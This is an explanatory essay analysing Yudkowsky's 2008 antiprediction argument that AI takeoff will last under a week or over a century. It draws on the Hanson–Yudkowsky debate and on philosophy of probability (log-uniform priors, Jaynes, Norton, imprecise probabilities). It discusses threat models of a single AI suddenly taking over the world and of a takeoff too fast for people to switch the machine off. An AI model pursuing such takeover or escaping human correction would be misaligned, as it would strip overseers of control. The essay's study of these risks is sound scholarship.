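# Antiprediction reasoning about the timing and speed of AI takeoff

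## What an antiprediction is and what it is aimed at

An antiprediction is a claim that sounds startling but is close to what a very spread-out probability distribution implies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI writer and researcher, explained the idea in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, a blog post of 9 December 2008. He used it to argue that an AI able to improve itself would probably not improve at the pace of human affairs. The same style of reasoning can also be used against confident predictions of when advanced AI will arrive.

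His first example is a man in the street in Australia. In a news story about a new national lottery, an interviewer asked him whether he would play and what he thought his odds were. "Fifty-fifty," he answered, since either he would win or he wouldn't. He gave each outcome half the probability because the descriptions "winning" and "not winning" sounded about equally simple. But "not winning" covers every combination of balls except one. If the lottery draws six balls from forty-five, there are 8,145,060 combinations, and his estimate is too high by a factor of about four million. The entire error comes from having a short name for one outcome and dwelling on it.

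"You won't win the lottery" is an antiprediction. It doesn't require evidence against a particular ticket, because nobody has evidence that the ticket will win.

Yudkowsky's second example is the aliens of television science fiction, many of whom have two arms, two legs, an upright walk and five fingers on each hand. Someone who says that real aliens won't look like humans is only declining to bet on a small fraction of the possible bodies, though the statement sounds like a claim to know something about aliens. Yudkowsky defined an antiprediction as a claim that is close to plain ignorance but sounds bold, because the narrowness of human experience distorts people's sense of how large the different parts of the answer space are.

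He extended the example to alien minds, predicting that they would have no sense of humour. A commenter objected that useful traits turn up in many kinds of mind. Rhyme looks like a human quirk, but it makes verse easier to remember for any creature whose memory links words that sound alike. If so, the traits of human minds are some evidence about alien ones. Another commenter replied that there are probably many other ways to solve the problems that humour solves, and asked what a solitary mind would do with it. A third doubted that anyone can map the possible minds by listing attributes, since such a list does not show which arrangements of atoms would work. These problems don't arise with a lottery, because everyone agrees on what the combinations are and the machine mixes the balls. With bodies, minds and lengths of time, somebody has to decide what to count, and has to know that nothing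 favours one region of the possibilities over another.

### Priors, and ways of spreading them

These arguments repeatedly use a few terms from probability theory. A *prior* is the set of probabilities a person holds before considering the evidence in question. For example, before tossing a coin from her purse, someone may give 99% probability to its being an ordinary coin. The *principle of indifference*, which the lottery player misapplied, is the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing favours one over another, so each face of an unexamined die gets one sixth.

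*Maximum entropy* extends that rule to cases where a person knows something. Of all the distributions that fit what they know, they choose the one with the most entropy, which is a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. For possibilities with probabilities p, entropy is −Σ p log p, which is largest when all the p are equal. Suppose that all anyone knows about a die is that its long-run average is 4.5, where a fair die averages 3.5. The maximum-entropy distribution, the most even one with that average, puts about 35% on the six, 24% on the five and 5% on the one.

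For a quantity that might lie anywhere across several powers of ten, a common choice is a *log-uniform* prior, which gives every factor of ten the same probability. If a firm employs between 1 and 100,000 people, the range covers five factors of ten, so this prior puts 20% on a staff of 1 to 10, 20% on 10 to 100, and so on. A prior that gives every headcount the same probability would instead put 90% on more than 10,000 employees. Someone using either prior could claim to be assuming as little as possible. The two priors differ in their *reference measure*, the choice of which ranges count as equally large. For a continuous quantity such as time, "most spread-out" has no meaning until someone has made that choice.

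A *base rate* is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. If 30 of the last 100 restaurants to open in a town closed within a year, the base rate for the next one is 30%, provided it belongs in the same reference class.

### Takeoff duration and arrival date

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and *takeoff duration* is how long that period lasts. The *arrival date* is the calendar date at which human-level AI, as a given forecast defines it, first exists. Evidence about the arrival date need not bear on takeoff duration, or vice versa, though the two are easy to confuse because people often say "soon" and "fast" together. Someone could expect human-level AI in 2030 followed by thirty years of gradual improvement, or in 2090 followed a week later by a vastly superhuman system.

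A *hard takeoff* lasts hours to weeks and a *soft takeoff* lasts years to decades; "FOOM" is slang for the hard kind. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky's scenario could take from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts measuring, but not decades. Speed matters, according to the retrospective, because in a slow takeoff it becomes obvious that something enormous is happening before the situation is desperate, and there is time to test weaker systems and involve governments. In a fast takeoff, conventional opinion may still put transformative AI thirty years away when it happens, so safety measures have to be ready beforehand.

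### The debate of 2008

Yudkowsky wrote his post near the end of a long public argument with Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who had also trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. After the two had debated again in person, Hanson dated the exchange to June through December 2008 in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*. The institute collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

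Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on a good deal, and the arrival date of machine intelligence was not their main dispute. Hanson wrote in November 2008 that both thought it would more likely than not appear within a century, that its impact would be almost without precedent, and that it could come from either direct programming or emulation (a computer copy of a real human brain). Hanson thought emulation would come first, in about two to six decades, while Yudkowsky favoured direct programming.

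Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how likely a single hand-coded AI was to change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. He later said in a comment that his figure was for one unfriendly AI suddenly taking over the world, and that even a 1% risk of that would be serious.

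That event has several parts, and a person can doubt any of them. Hanson's "real sticking point" was locality, the idea that one project could race ahead of everyone else. He could imagine the whole AI sector growing very quickly, and he expected a transition lasting several years, based on past jumps in economic growth. But he found it hard to imagine one developer leaving the rest behind, because he thought AI systems improve mostly by accumulating a lot of content, much of which developers would share. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depended mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insights, which a small team might find. The antiprediction is only about how sudden the change would be, so someone could accept it in full and still agree with Hanson that no single AI will take over.

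Hanson and Yudkowsky also had different speeds in mind. Hanson understood Yudkowsky to expect capability to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in roughly a week. Yudkowsky answered that this didn't sound right, and that he expected it to take some number of years to bring an AI up to a critical point. The AI would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude until it could build molecular nanotechnology, and would improve further after that.

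### Two uses, and the trouble with the bolder one

One of the method's two targets is the assumption that takeoff will last a length of time familiar to humans, such as a few years. Yudkowsky's antiprediction was that if an AI takes off at all, it will probably need less than a week or more than a century, because the range between a week and a century is small on a scale that covers every possible duration.

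Antipredictions are also aimed at narrow arrival dates for AI. Yudkowsky recalled during the debate that, when he was younger, he extrapolated Moore's law, the steady doubling in the number of transistors on a chip, to predict the year when computers would match the brain. He stopped when he realised that the hardware an AI needs depends on how well its designers understand intelligence, which nobody could quantify. From then on he kept to qualitative claims of the form "things should speed up here". A person who spreads the arrival of human-level AI evenly over the next fifty years gives each year a 2% chance. This leaves them about as uncertain of the date as they were at the start. It also doesn't support confidence that AI is far off, since being sure that AI won't arrive in the next twenty years takes as much evidence as being sure that it will.

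The claim that takeoff will last "less than a week or more than a century" sounds strange, but it still only expresses ignorance about the duration. Yudkowsky turned it into a forecast of hard takeoff by adding that an AI that took more than a century would lose out to one that took less than a week. This may be right, but it is a claim about competition between AIs, and it does not follow from a spread-out prior.

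Readers noticed this at once. The post begins by recommending that people picture several possible futures instead of staking everything on one. The first commenter complained that Yudkowsky had used this opening to return to a single prediction. The commenter wrote that when other people said outcomes besides FOOM were possible, Yudkowsky kept answering with arguments that FOOM was possible, as if these showed it was inevitable. Two days later, Yudkowsky listed his positions in *What I Think, If Not Why* and conceded that most AIs, even self-modifying ones, would not take off at all. A reader asked why he didn't then antipredict that none would. Yudkowsky called this a reasonable question from the standpoint of antiprediction and referred the reader to his earlier articles. Any answer in those articles has to come from a theory of how self-improvement works, and a person who has such a theory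 is no longer reasoning from ignorance.

In the list, Yudkowsky also conceded that the core of his argument did not need a one-week takeoff and would still hold if takeoff lasted two years, which is inside the window he had just called narrow. Hanson remarked that if such an AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is "hardly unheard-of". By then they were arguing about secrecy, and the argument depended very little on the odd-sounding claim about weeks and centuries.

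When Yudkowsky pointed out how many of the smallest physically meaningful intervals of time fit into a week, Hanson compared himself to the woman in the Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. Hanson objected that the size of the scale doesn't show how easy it will be to find many powerful improvements to an AI's design. He was right, but Yudkowsky had not quite claimed otherwise. Yudkowsky called his own timescale story "pretty naive" and offered it as an illustration. He wrote that he was more comfortable with an antiprediction when several separate arguments supported it, each sufficient by itself and simple enough to print on a T-shirt. In one such slogan, he asked what happens to the doubling of computer power once computers are doing the research. In another, he asked the reader to imagine an AI suddenly acquiring a thousand times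 as much power, when the human brain has only four times the volume of a chimpanzee's. Most of the case for a hard takeoff rests on these arguments about causes.

### Three tests of strength

Yudkowsky ended the post with three tests he used to judge the strength of his own predictions. The first is to ask, "What do you think you know, and why do you think you know it?" Nobody has observed the future, so any confidence about it needs a reason that a person can state.

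The second test is to ask how worried one feels about later having to write an excuse for why the thing happened anyway. A person who feels no such worry believes the prediction as an ordinary fact, and should then ask why. A commenter calling himself Unknown gave Yudkowsky something close to a real trial of this test. Unknown expected someone to build a superintelligent AI without any attention to safety and the world not to end, and he looked forward to Yudkowsky's excuses. Yudkowsky offered to take $10 immediately and pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if that happened. Unknown paid the $10. Ignoring interest and the wait, those terms are good for Yudkowsky only if he gives the scenario less than a 1% chance. However, the bet was about whether such an AI would be fatal, so it is little evidence of how long he thought a takeoff would last.

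The third test is to imagine that Nature hears the whole clever analysis and replies, "So what?", and to ask how indignant one would be. Yudkowsky compared this with waking up to read that Mars had begun to orbit the Sun in squares or, as a somewhat weaker case, that banks were charging negative interest on loans. A commenter pointed out that the second had already happened, at least briefly, and linked to a *New York Times* markets report from that week. Indignation measures how firmly a person holds a belief, and people often hold false beliefs firmly. Only asking for reasons, which the first test involves directly and the other two eventually, bears on whether the belief is true.

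Yudkowsky had asked Hanson the "So what?" question three weeks earlier, wanting to know how surprised Hanson would be if the historical series of growth rates he relied on failed to continue. Hanson gave that a probability of between a quarter and a half, which he said amounted to only one or two bits of surprise.

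## Arguments from ignorance: probability spread over a logarithmic time scale

Yudkowsky's claim about weeks and centuries comes from a short calculation in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*. He imagined an AI running on 2 GHz processor cores, which perform two billion operations per second. He measured takeoff in sequential operations, which must run one after another, so adding processors doesn't speed them up. He guessed that any AI that takes off at all is likely to need either fewer than 10¹⁵ of these operations or more than 10¹⁹, because the region in between "isn't all that wide a target".

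At 2 GHz, 10¹⁵ operations take 500,000 seconds, or 5.8 days, and 10¹⁹ take five billion seconds, or 158 years. Yudkowsky rounded these to a week and a century. The exact clock speed matters little, because on a processor twice as fast the bounds drop to 2.9 days and 79 years, which still span four orders of magnitude.

Counting in factors of ten matters a great deal, because if operations are counted one at a time, the region between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁹ is 9,999 times as wide as the whole region below it. Yudkowsky counted in factors of ten because a week contains 10⁴⁹ Planck intervals. The Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, is a unit derived from constants of nature. On an exponential scale from the Planck time to the age of the universe, he saw nothing special about the human timescale, on which neurons fire at most about 200 times a second.

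He admitted that this version was naive, so nobody should hold him to the exact figures. But a more careful version would still have to set outer limits on the scale and choose what to spread the probability over, and the result would depend on both choices.

### Outer limits

A log-uniform prior needs a shortest and a longest possible duration. Yudkowsky's remarks suggest the Planck time and the age of the universe as these limits. The table gives rounded probabilities for each region under those limits and two other pairs.

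| Limits of the scale | Under 5.8 days | 5.8 days to 158 years | Over 158 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planck time to age of the universe | 80% | 7% | 13% |
| One operation to age of the universe | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| One hour to 1,000 years | 31% | 58% | 12% |

Yudkowsky's limits give the middle region a probability of 7%, which makes the antiprediction look safe. However, the prior also puts 56% of the probability on takeoffs shorter than a single operation of a 2 GHz processor, because 34 of the 61 factors of ten between the limits lie below that duration. Starting the scale at one operation removes this absurd result and doubles the middle region's probability to 15%, but it still leaves about a 35% chance of a takeoff lasting less than a second.

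Someone else might think a takeoff must last at least an hour, because the AI has to test its changes, and won't last more than 1,000 years. For that person the middle region gets 58%, and Yudkowsky's startling claim is more likely false than true. All three rows use the same rule and scale. To choose between them, a person has to know something about how quickly an AI could possibly improve itself.

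Leaving the limits off doesn't help. Norton (2010) ran into this problem in *Cosmic Confusions* when analysing the doomsday argument, which tries to infer how long a process will last from how long it has lasted so far. If the answer must not depend on whether we measure time in days or years, the probability density for the total duration T has to be proportional to 1/T, which is the log-uniform form. Without an upper limit, this density gives any finite stretch of time a finite weight and everything after it an infinite weight, so all the support goes to arbitrarily late times. Without a lower limit, arbitrarily short durations also get infinite weight.

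### The choice of scale

Suppose two people both think a takeoff will last somewhere between a nanosecond and a century, and neither has any other evidence. One spreads the probability evenly over factors of ten, and the other spreads it evenly over years.

| Takeoff duration | Even over factors of ten | Even over years |
|---|---|---|
| One to three years | 2.6% | 2% |
| Under a week | 80% | 0.02% |
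| Over ten years | 5.4% | 90% |

The two people assign nearly the same probability to a takeoff of one to three years, but they disagree widely about other durations. The median takeoff lasts 1.8 seconds for the first person and fifty years for the second. A third person who spread the probability evenly over speeds instead of durations would put half of it on takeoffs of less than two nanoseconds.

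There is therefore reason to doubt a confident forecast of "one to three years" whether the scale is logarithmic or linear. But the argument for expecting a fast takeoff because short durations make up most of the logarithmic scale fails on a linear scale of years. This weakens Yudkowsky's use of the method more than the method itself.

The doubt about "one to three years" holds on all three scales because that range is a small part of each, but Yudkowsky's middle region is not small on every scale. If no takeoff can last more than a century, the prior that is even over years puts more than 99.9% of the probability in that region, between 5.8 days and a century. If the limit is the age of the universe, the same prior gives the middle region only about one part in a hundred million, but it gives nearly all the rest to takeoffs of more than 158 years. Rejecting the middle region this way therefore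 means predicting an extremely slow takeoff. The doubt about a narrow range also depends on the limits. Someone who is confident that takeoff will last between a month and thirty years, and spreads the probability evenly over factors of ten within those limits, gives "one to three years" about 19%.

### Why ignorance does not choose a scale

Maximum entropy does not settle which prior over takeoff durations assumes less. It works for a shuffled deck of cards because swapping the labels on any two cards leaves the problem the same, so the cards must have equal probabilities. Swapping "three seconds" with "thirty years" changes the question about takeoff, so the same argument cannot show that those durations are equally probable.

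The mathematics reflects this difference. For a continuous quantity x, the obvious formula for entropy, −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, gives different answers when someone switches from x to log x. The physicist Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, started from the discrete case, let the points crowd together, and arrived at a different formula:

H = −∫ p(x) log [p(x) / m(x)] dx

Here p is the probability density and m is the reference measure, which Jaynes called the invariant measure. It is the density of the points he started with. The value of H no longer depends on the choice between x and log x, but somebody has to supply m. When a person knows only the outer limits, the prior p that maximises H is proportional to m.

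Even someone nearly certain that takeoff will last two years could therefore claim maximum entropy by using their own opinion as m. The same mistake of treating entropy as absolute occurs in arguments about arrival dates, and Yudkowsky later attributed it to an invented opponent named Humbali.

Jaynes also warned that maximum entropy reliably predicts only quantities for which it produces a sharply peaked distribution. It works in the physics of gases because a gas has so many possible microscopic states that the quantities of interest hardly vary between them. The prediction that you won't win the lottery easily meets this standard, but an 80% chance of a takeoff in under a week does not, even for someone who accepts the logarithmic time scale.

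The problem with indifference is much older than the debate about AI. *Indifference*, van Fraassen's chapter on symmetry and probability, gives the example of a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. If probability is spread evenly over edge lengths, the probability that a cube has an edge of less than 1 cm is 1/2. Such a cube also has faces of less than 1 cm² and a volume of less than 1 cm³. But spreading probability evenly over face areas, which go up to 4 cm², gives 1/4, and spreading it evenly over volumes, which go up to 8 cm³, gives 1/8. All three calculations describe the same cubes, so at most one answer can be right.

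The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a geometrical puzzle of this kind in 1889. Someone draws a line at random across a circle. What is the probability that the part inside the circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? If the line's distance from the centre is uniformly distributed, the answer is 1/2. If the points where it crosses the circumference are uniform, it is 1/3, and if its midpoint is uniform over the area of the circle, it is 1/4. Most writers concluded that the question has no answer until someone explains what "at random" means. As van Fraassen points out, this gives up the principle of indifference, which was meant to supply a distribution when the question doesn't specify one.

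### Jaynes's defence, applied to takeoff

Jaynes thought that the critics had rejected too much. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he recalled that James Clerk Maxwell had correctly predicted the viscosity of gases by treating certain arrangements of molecules as equally possible, without any data on how often they occur. According to Jaynes, the mistake was to apply indifference to events, which relies on intuition, and he proposed applying it to problems instead. If two problems are the same in every stated respect, they must have the same solution, and this can be enough to determine the answer.

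Bertrand didn't specify the circle's size or position, so if his question has an answer, it can't change when the circle is shrunk or moved. Lines that cross one circle at uniformly distributed points don't do so on a smaller circle inside it. If the midpoints of the chords are uniformly distributed, they no longer are once the circle moves. Only the solution in which the lines' distances from the centre are uniformly distributed passes both tests, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws at a five-inch circle, and the chord lengths from the 128 straws that landed across it closely matched Jaynes's predictions.

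Jaynes gave a similar defence of the log-uniform prior in 1968. Two observers want to estimate how often some random event occurs, and their watches run at different rates. Neither has any idea of the timescale, so they are in the same state of knowledge and should start from priors of the same form, even though their numbers differ. The only prior that allows this is the log-uniform one, which is proportional to one over the event's rate. It also gives the same answers for speeds as for durations, whereas a prior that is even over one is far from even over the other. If someone really knew nothing about the timescale of takeoff, this would be a good reason to spread probability evenly over factors of ten rather than over years.

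Spreading probability evenly over a logarithmic time scale requires that the problem look the same after a change of scale, and takeoff fails this condition. A takeoff of one to ten seconds differs from one a million times longer, about 12 to 116 days, in ways that bear on which is more likely. In ten seconds a single 2 GHz core performs twenty billion operations, and nobody outside the computer can do anything. In 116 days people can notice, buy more hardware, start new experiments or switch the machine off. In Norton's example, someone who knows that oaks live for 400 to 500 years will reason very differently about an oak that is 100 days old and one that is 100 years old. People know much less about AI takeoff than about oaks, but they do know something about it.

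Jaynes conceded that a change of scale from the size of an atom to the size of the galaxy does not turn any earthly problem into an equivalent one, but added that the argument still holds within the range over which a person is really ignorant. A defender of the log-uniform prior can restrict it to that range, but then has to say where the ignorance begins and ends. It is hard to justify a range from the Planck time to the age of the universe this way. A range from an hour to 1,000 years is easier to defend, and it favours the region that Yudkowsky wanted to rule out.

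Even if everyone agreed on the range, the log-uniform prior would have another problem. It handles powers and ratios well, but can give inconsistent answers when addition is involved. Van Fraassen shows that it resolves the cube factory problem as long as the question excludes zero. If a cube's edge is between 1 and 3 cm, the probability that it is below 2 cm is 0.631, and so is the probability that the area of a face is below 4 cm². But suppose a glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. The probability that at least half is water is 0.267 if the share of water is log-uniform, and 0.5 if the ratio of wine to water is. In 1973 Jaynes admitted that he did not see how to apply his method clearly to a puzzle of this kind, and suggested that it might have no solution that respects everything the puzzle leaves unspecified.

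If takeoff happens in stages, its duration is also a sum. Suppose there are ten consecutive stages, and someone gives the length of each a log-uniform prior from a nanosecond to a century. If the stages are independent, the chance that every stage takes less than a week is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance that the whole takeoff lasts less than a week is at most about 11%. Applying the same prior to the total duration would give 80%. The independence assumption lowers the figure and may well be wrong, but van Fraassen counts it as part of the traditional principle of indifference. Someone ignorant of both the stage lengths and the total therefore has to choose which to give the log-uniform prior.

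Later work casts doubt on getting answers from symmetry alone. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) describes another simple experiment on Bertrand's question, whose result also fits a symmetry argument but differs from Jaynes's solution. It concludes that his method can't remove the ambiguities of indifference and still requires a definite account of how the lines are selected. People can watch how straws fall, but the corresponding account for takeoff would be a theory of what determines how long takeoffs last, which would make the prior unnecessary.

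### No evidence for, and evidence against

All of these objections assume that ignorance should be represented by some probability distribution. Norton rejects this assumption, arguing that a single distribution can't represent the difference between evidence that fails to support a claim and evidence that counts against it.

*The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (Benétreau-Dupin, 2014) illustrates the difference with two claims about Shakespeare. The first is that *The Tempest* has exactly 16,633 words. Someone who considers 20,000 different lengths equally plausible would give this a probability of 1/20,000. The second is that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*, which they would also consider very improbable. Yet only the second claim would surprise them if it turned out to be true, since the play had to have some number of words.

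According to Norton, people who miss this distinction commit what he calls the inductive disjunctive fallacy. They take many possibilities that the evidence doesn't bear on, give each a small probability, join most of them with "or", and end up with strong support for the combination. His examples come from cosmology, but the claim about weeks and centuries has the same form. On the scale from the Planck time to the age of the universe, it joins about 57 factors of ten at 1.6% each to reach 93%, though no evidence favours any of them. In Norton's own system, complete neutrality means giving the same value to every claim the evidence leaves open and to the denial of each. "Takeoff will last one to three years" and "takeoff won't last one to three years" would then get the same value.

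Evidence doesn't necessarily remove the effect of an arbitrary prior. Norton imagines one that gives one possibility a probability of 0.00095 and another 0.00005. If evidence later rules out everything except these two, their probabilities become 95% and 5%, though no evidence favours either. The same happens with the two priors over takeoff durations from a nanosecond to a century. Suppose we learn that takeoff will last either less than a week or between one and three years. The prior spread evenly over factors of ten then gives the shorter duration a probability of 97%, while the prior spread evenly over years gives it 1%.

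Norton accepts the use of probability when facts about the case justify it, as they do for the decay of a radioactive atom. A machine that thoroughly mixes numbered balls surely justifies it too, so his objection does not apply to the antiprediction about the lottery. But there is no known mechanism that mixes the durations of takeoffs in a similar way.

Norton's position gives no guidance to someone deciding how much to spend on preparing for a fast takeoff, because it assigns every open possibility the same value. He also says that he knows of no adequate way to represent the full range between neutral and unfavourable evidence. His argument is strongest when the evidence is completely neutral, but that is an extreme case, since people know something about computers, factories and research. The objection shows that Yudkowsky's 93% does not measure evidential support, but it leaves open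 what a person with a little evidence should believe.

### Using many priors at once

A less drastic answer is to keep probabilities but not require a single distribution. *Imprecise probabilities* represent a person's opinion as a set of distributions. Benétreau-Dupin, who defends this approach against Norton, compares the set to a committee. Each member has ordinary probabilities, and the committee as a whole holds only the opinions that all its members share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, the standard way to learn from evidence is to update each distribution by the usual rule, dropping any that gave the evidence zero probability. The range from the lowest to the highest probability in the set then shows how closely the distributions agree.

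Suppose a committee has two members, one who spreads probability evenly over factors of ten and one who spreads it evenly over years. Their probabilities that takeoff will last one to three years range from 2% to 2.6%, while their probabilities that it will last under a week range from 0.02% to 80%. The committee can therefore doubt the forecast of one to three years while having no view about a fast takeoff, which is about as much as the calculations justify.

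The answer depends on who sits on the committee. If a new member spreads the probability evenly over the first five years, that member gives "one to three years" 40%, and the committee can no longer call it unlikely. Benétreau-Dupin represents near-ignorance with a pattern in which each of three members puts 90% on a different possibility and 5% on each of the others. If the possibilities are under a week, a week to a century, and over a century, two members give 95% to the claim that takeoff will avoid the middle range, and the third gives it 10%. Using a committee therefore replaces the choice of a reference measure with a choice of members. This is some improvement, because a person can include several scales instead of pretending that one is neutral, but somebody still has to decide which priors are reasonable.

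Admitting every possible prior would avoid that decision but make it impossible to learn. Some priors would be so extreme that no realistic amount of evidence could shift them, so the set's range of probabilities would stay at 0 to 100%. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, discusses it as a difficulty for people who include every distribution that their evidence allows. Benétreau-Dupin recommends leaving the extreme priors out. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia does not affect a large class of these sets, and offers them as a solution to the factory puzzle as well. Norton is not persuaded, and regards sets of distributions as an attempt to use ordinary probabilities to imitate a kind of reasoning that doesn't follow the rules of probability.

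### Whether durations cluster

A spread-out prior also assumes that outcomes don't cluster. Carl Shulman challenged this assumption in a 2008 comment, using rhyme as an example. He argued that useful traits recur across minds. If so, humans probably have a good portion of the common ones. Human experience is then a small and biased sample of the possibilities, and it makes sense to assign the familiar region more probability than its share of the volume.

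Shulman's argument carries over from minds to durations if many different AI systems would face the same delays. An AI that needs new chips or experimental results has to wait for them. Large training runs currently take weeks or months, and chip factories take years to build. If most ways of becoming much more capable require steps like these, takeoffs will cluster around months and years, however wide the scale is. The human timescale would then be special after all, because the first such AI will start out in a world that people built and run at their own pace.

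Another commenter under the post thought that the escalation leading up to the first genius-level AI might happen on a human timescale, and complained that Yudkowsky kept replying that it must eventually become much faster. Both claims can be true. An AI might need ten years to get from roughly human ability to the point where delays of this kind no longer hold it back, and a week for everything after that. If takeoff is defined as starting at human level, this one would last about ten years.

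The reply to Shulman, that there are probably other ways to solve the same problem, applies here too. An AI might find better algorithms for the chips it already has instead of waiting for a factory. If most designs share a shortcut like this, takeoff durations will cluster at hours or days instead. Shulman's objection therefore replaces the even spread with the question of which obstacles most AI systems will share and how long those take to overcome. It doesn't favour a slow takeoff over a fast one. Yudkowsky separately argues that recursion leaves little room for a middle course, which is an answer to that question and doesn't rely on ignorance.

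## Historical cases: cascades that ran and self-improvement that stopped

Past episodes in which one improvement led to many others can help show which obstacles a self-improving AI would face. In Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008), a dialogue set when our ancestors were still chipping hand axes, a Believer predicts that brains will one day design complicated machines far faster than natural selection can. A Skeptic replies that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything like that. The Skeptic reasons sensibly from the record but is badly wrong, so a long period without sudden change doesn't rule one out. However, Yudkowsky chose a case whose outcome was already known.

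### Five sources of discontinuity

Yudkowsky then listed five sources of discontinuity, or reasons why steady effort might produce a sudden jump in results. He described three in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) and added recursion and magic the next day.

A *cascade* is a series of different improvements in which each makes the next more likely. Yudkowsky compared it to falling up the stairs, where each stair makes it easier to fall up another. A cascade can continue even if the effort behind it doesn't increase, as long as each gain brings another within reach.

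In a *cycle*, the same step repeats and its output becomes the next input, as when a firm reinvests its profits. Whether the chain of improvements grows depends on the multiplication factor k, the average number of further improvements that one improvement sets off. The chain dies out if k is below one and grows if k is above one, as the number of neutrons did in Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor. Nobody can make the same software improvement twice, so for an AI k would only be a rough average over many different improvements.

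An *insight* is knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. For contrast, Yudkowsky imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, and later to add 6 to odd numbers. They never acquire general addition, because the special cases cover nearly everything they need. He thought natural selection had occasionally produced something close to an insight. Ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, could make many more kinds of protein than cells were using when ribosomes evolved.

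*Recursion* is improvement of the process that produces improvements. Yudkowsky arranged human achievement in levels. Evolution shaped the brain's algorithms, people use their brains to do science, and the knowledge science produces helps someone build a bridge. A change at a higher level affects everything below it, so a better brain would help with bridges, science, and designing still better brains. Hanson asked why "recursion" should apply only to changes in mental architecture, when many past inventions had also widened the range of things people could change. He added that such inventions had very rarely changed the rate of growth.

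*Magic* is Yudkowsky's name for feats that people at an earlier stage could not have foreseen. Victorians might have predicted gigantic engines, but not nanotechnology. He concluded that anyone who builds a mind smarter than their own should expect it to find faster routes than they can imagine. Magic describes a limit on what forecasters can foresee, not a mechanism that speeds up an AI. A commenter replied that people are also bad at predicting which apparently impossible feats will prove possible, so past surprises don't make any particular feat likely.

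### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky's main example of a cascade is the evolution of humans from chimpanzee-like ancestors. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated a few million years ago, and the human brain is now about three times as large as that of a typical primate of the same body size. Yudkowsky wrote that humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their DNA, while Edge, an online magazine of science essays, gives 98.7%. Neither number measures how similar the brains are, since the same gene can be far more active in one species than in the other.

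He presented the rest of his account as conjecture. He guessed that modelling other minds led to better models of oneself, then to language, then politics, then a growing advantage for those who could outwit their rivals. He ended the list with "or something", because fossils don't show what happened in what order. Even the starting point, modelling other minds, was uncertain. According to Edge, Daniel Povinelli ran an experiment in the 1990s in which chimpanzees begged for food from people with buckets over their heads as often as from people who could see them. Later experiments in which chimpanzees competed for food suggested that they do keep track of what others can see.

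Yudkowsky considered other explanations too. Apes may have lacked a single crucial component, in which case an AI might also leap ahead when its designers add the last part. But if the human lineage needed many changes in sequence, an AI's designers may have to find many too. Yudkowsky wrote in December 2008 that the evidence only "lightly suggests" a critical threshold, since a few million years is enough time for a good deal of complex adaptation. He also suggested that our ancestors might have become more curious and used the brainpower they already had in new ways. In that case he would not expect the same jump in AI, because its designers can direct it at useful problems from the start.

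In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, he summarized the argument by saying that humans are so similar to chimpanzees in brain design, and so much more powerful, that the upward slope must be very steep. A commenter objected that bottlenose dolphins have brains about as large as ours, and twice as large as those of other dolphins, but are not vastly more capable than their relatives. This counts against the idea that a bigger brain is enough, but a cascade of design changes could still have had a large effect.

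In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had "a sample size of one" and that natural selection works very differently from human thought. Timing is another difficulty, because the human step took millions of years and looks sudden only in comparison with the roughly 500 million years that animals have had brains. It took about 1% of that time, and the same share of AI's seventy-year history would be about eight months. Nothing justifies applying the same ratio to AI, and a different starting date would give a different answer. But without some such rule, the human case implies no takeoff duration at all, and this rule gives one that Yudkowsky's antiprediction excludes.

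### The objection from culture

Some people doubt that better brains explain most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years but began farming only in the last 12,000. Almost everything that makes humans powerful compared with other animals appeared during that time, while their brains changed little. On this view, people are powerful mostly because each generation inherits what earlier ones learned. A person who grew up without this inherited knowledge would not build a radio or even make a good bow.

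If the objection is right, AI may already have made much of the jump. Developers train current systems on an enormous amount of human writing, so the systems start with a large share of the accumulated knowledge and can't gain it again.

Yudkowsky's side replies that chimpanzees had just as long to accumulate knowledge and built up very little, so some difference in the brain must have let humans accumulate more. That difference might be small and still have enormous consequences. Yudkowsky also pointed to the sudden increase in the sophistication of human artefacts some tens of thousands of years ago.

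The reply shows that a modest biological change can open up a new way of improving. But people then took thousands of years to improve, because they could only do so as fast as they could learn, teach and experiment. To make a comparable jump, an AI would need a new way of improving that human culture has not already given it. Yudkowsky proposed the ability to do AI theory as well as human researchers. That might be such a change, but the human case provides no evidence about what would happen after it.

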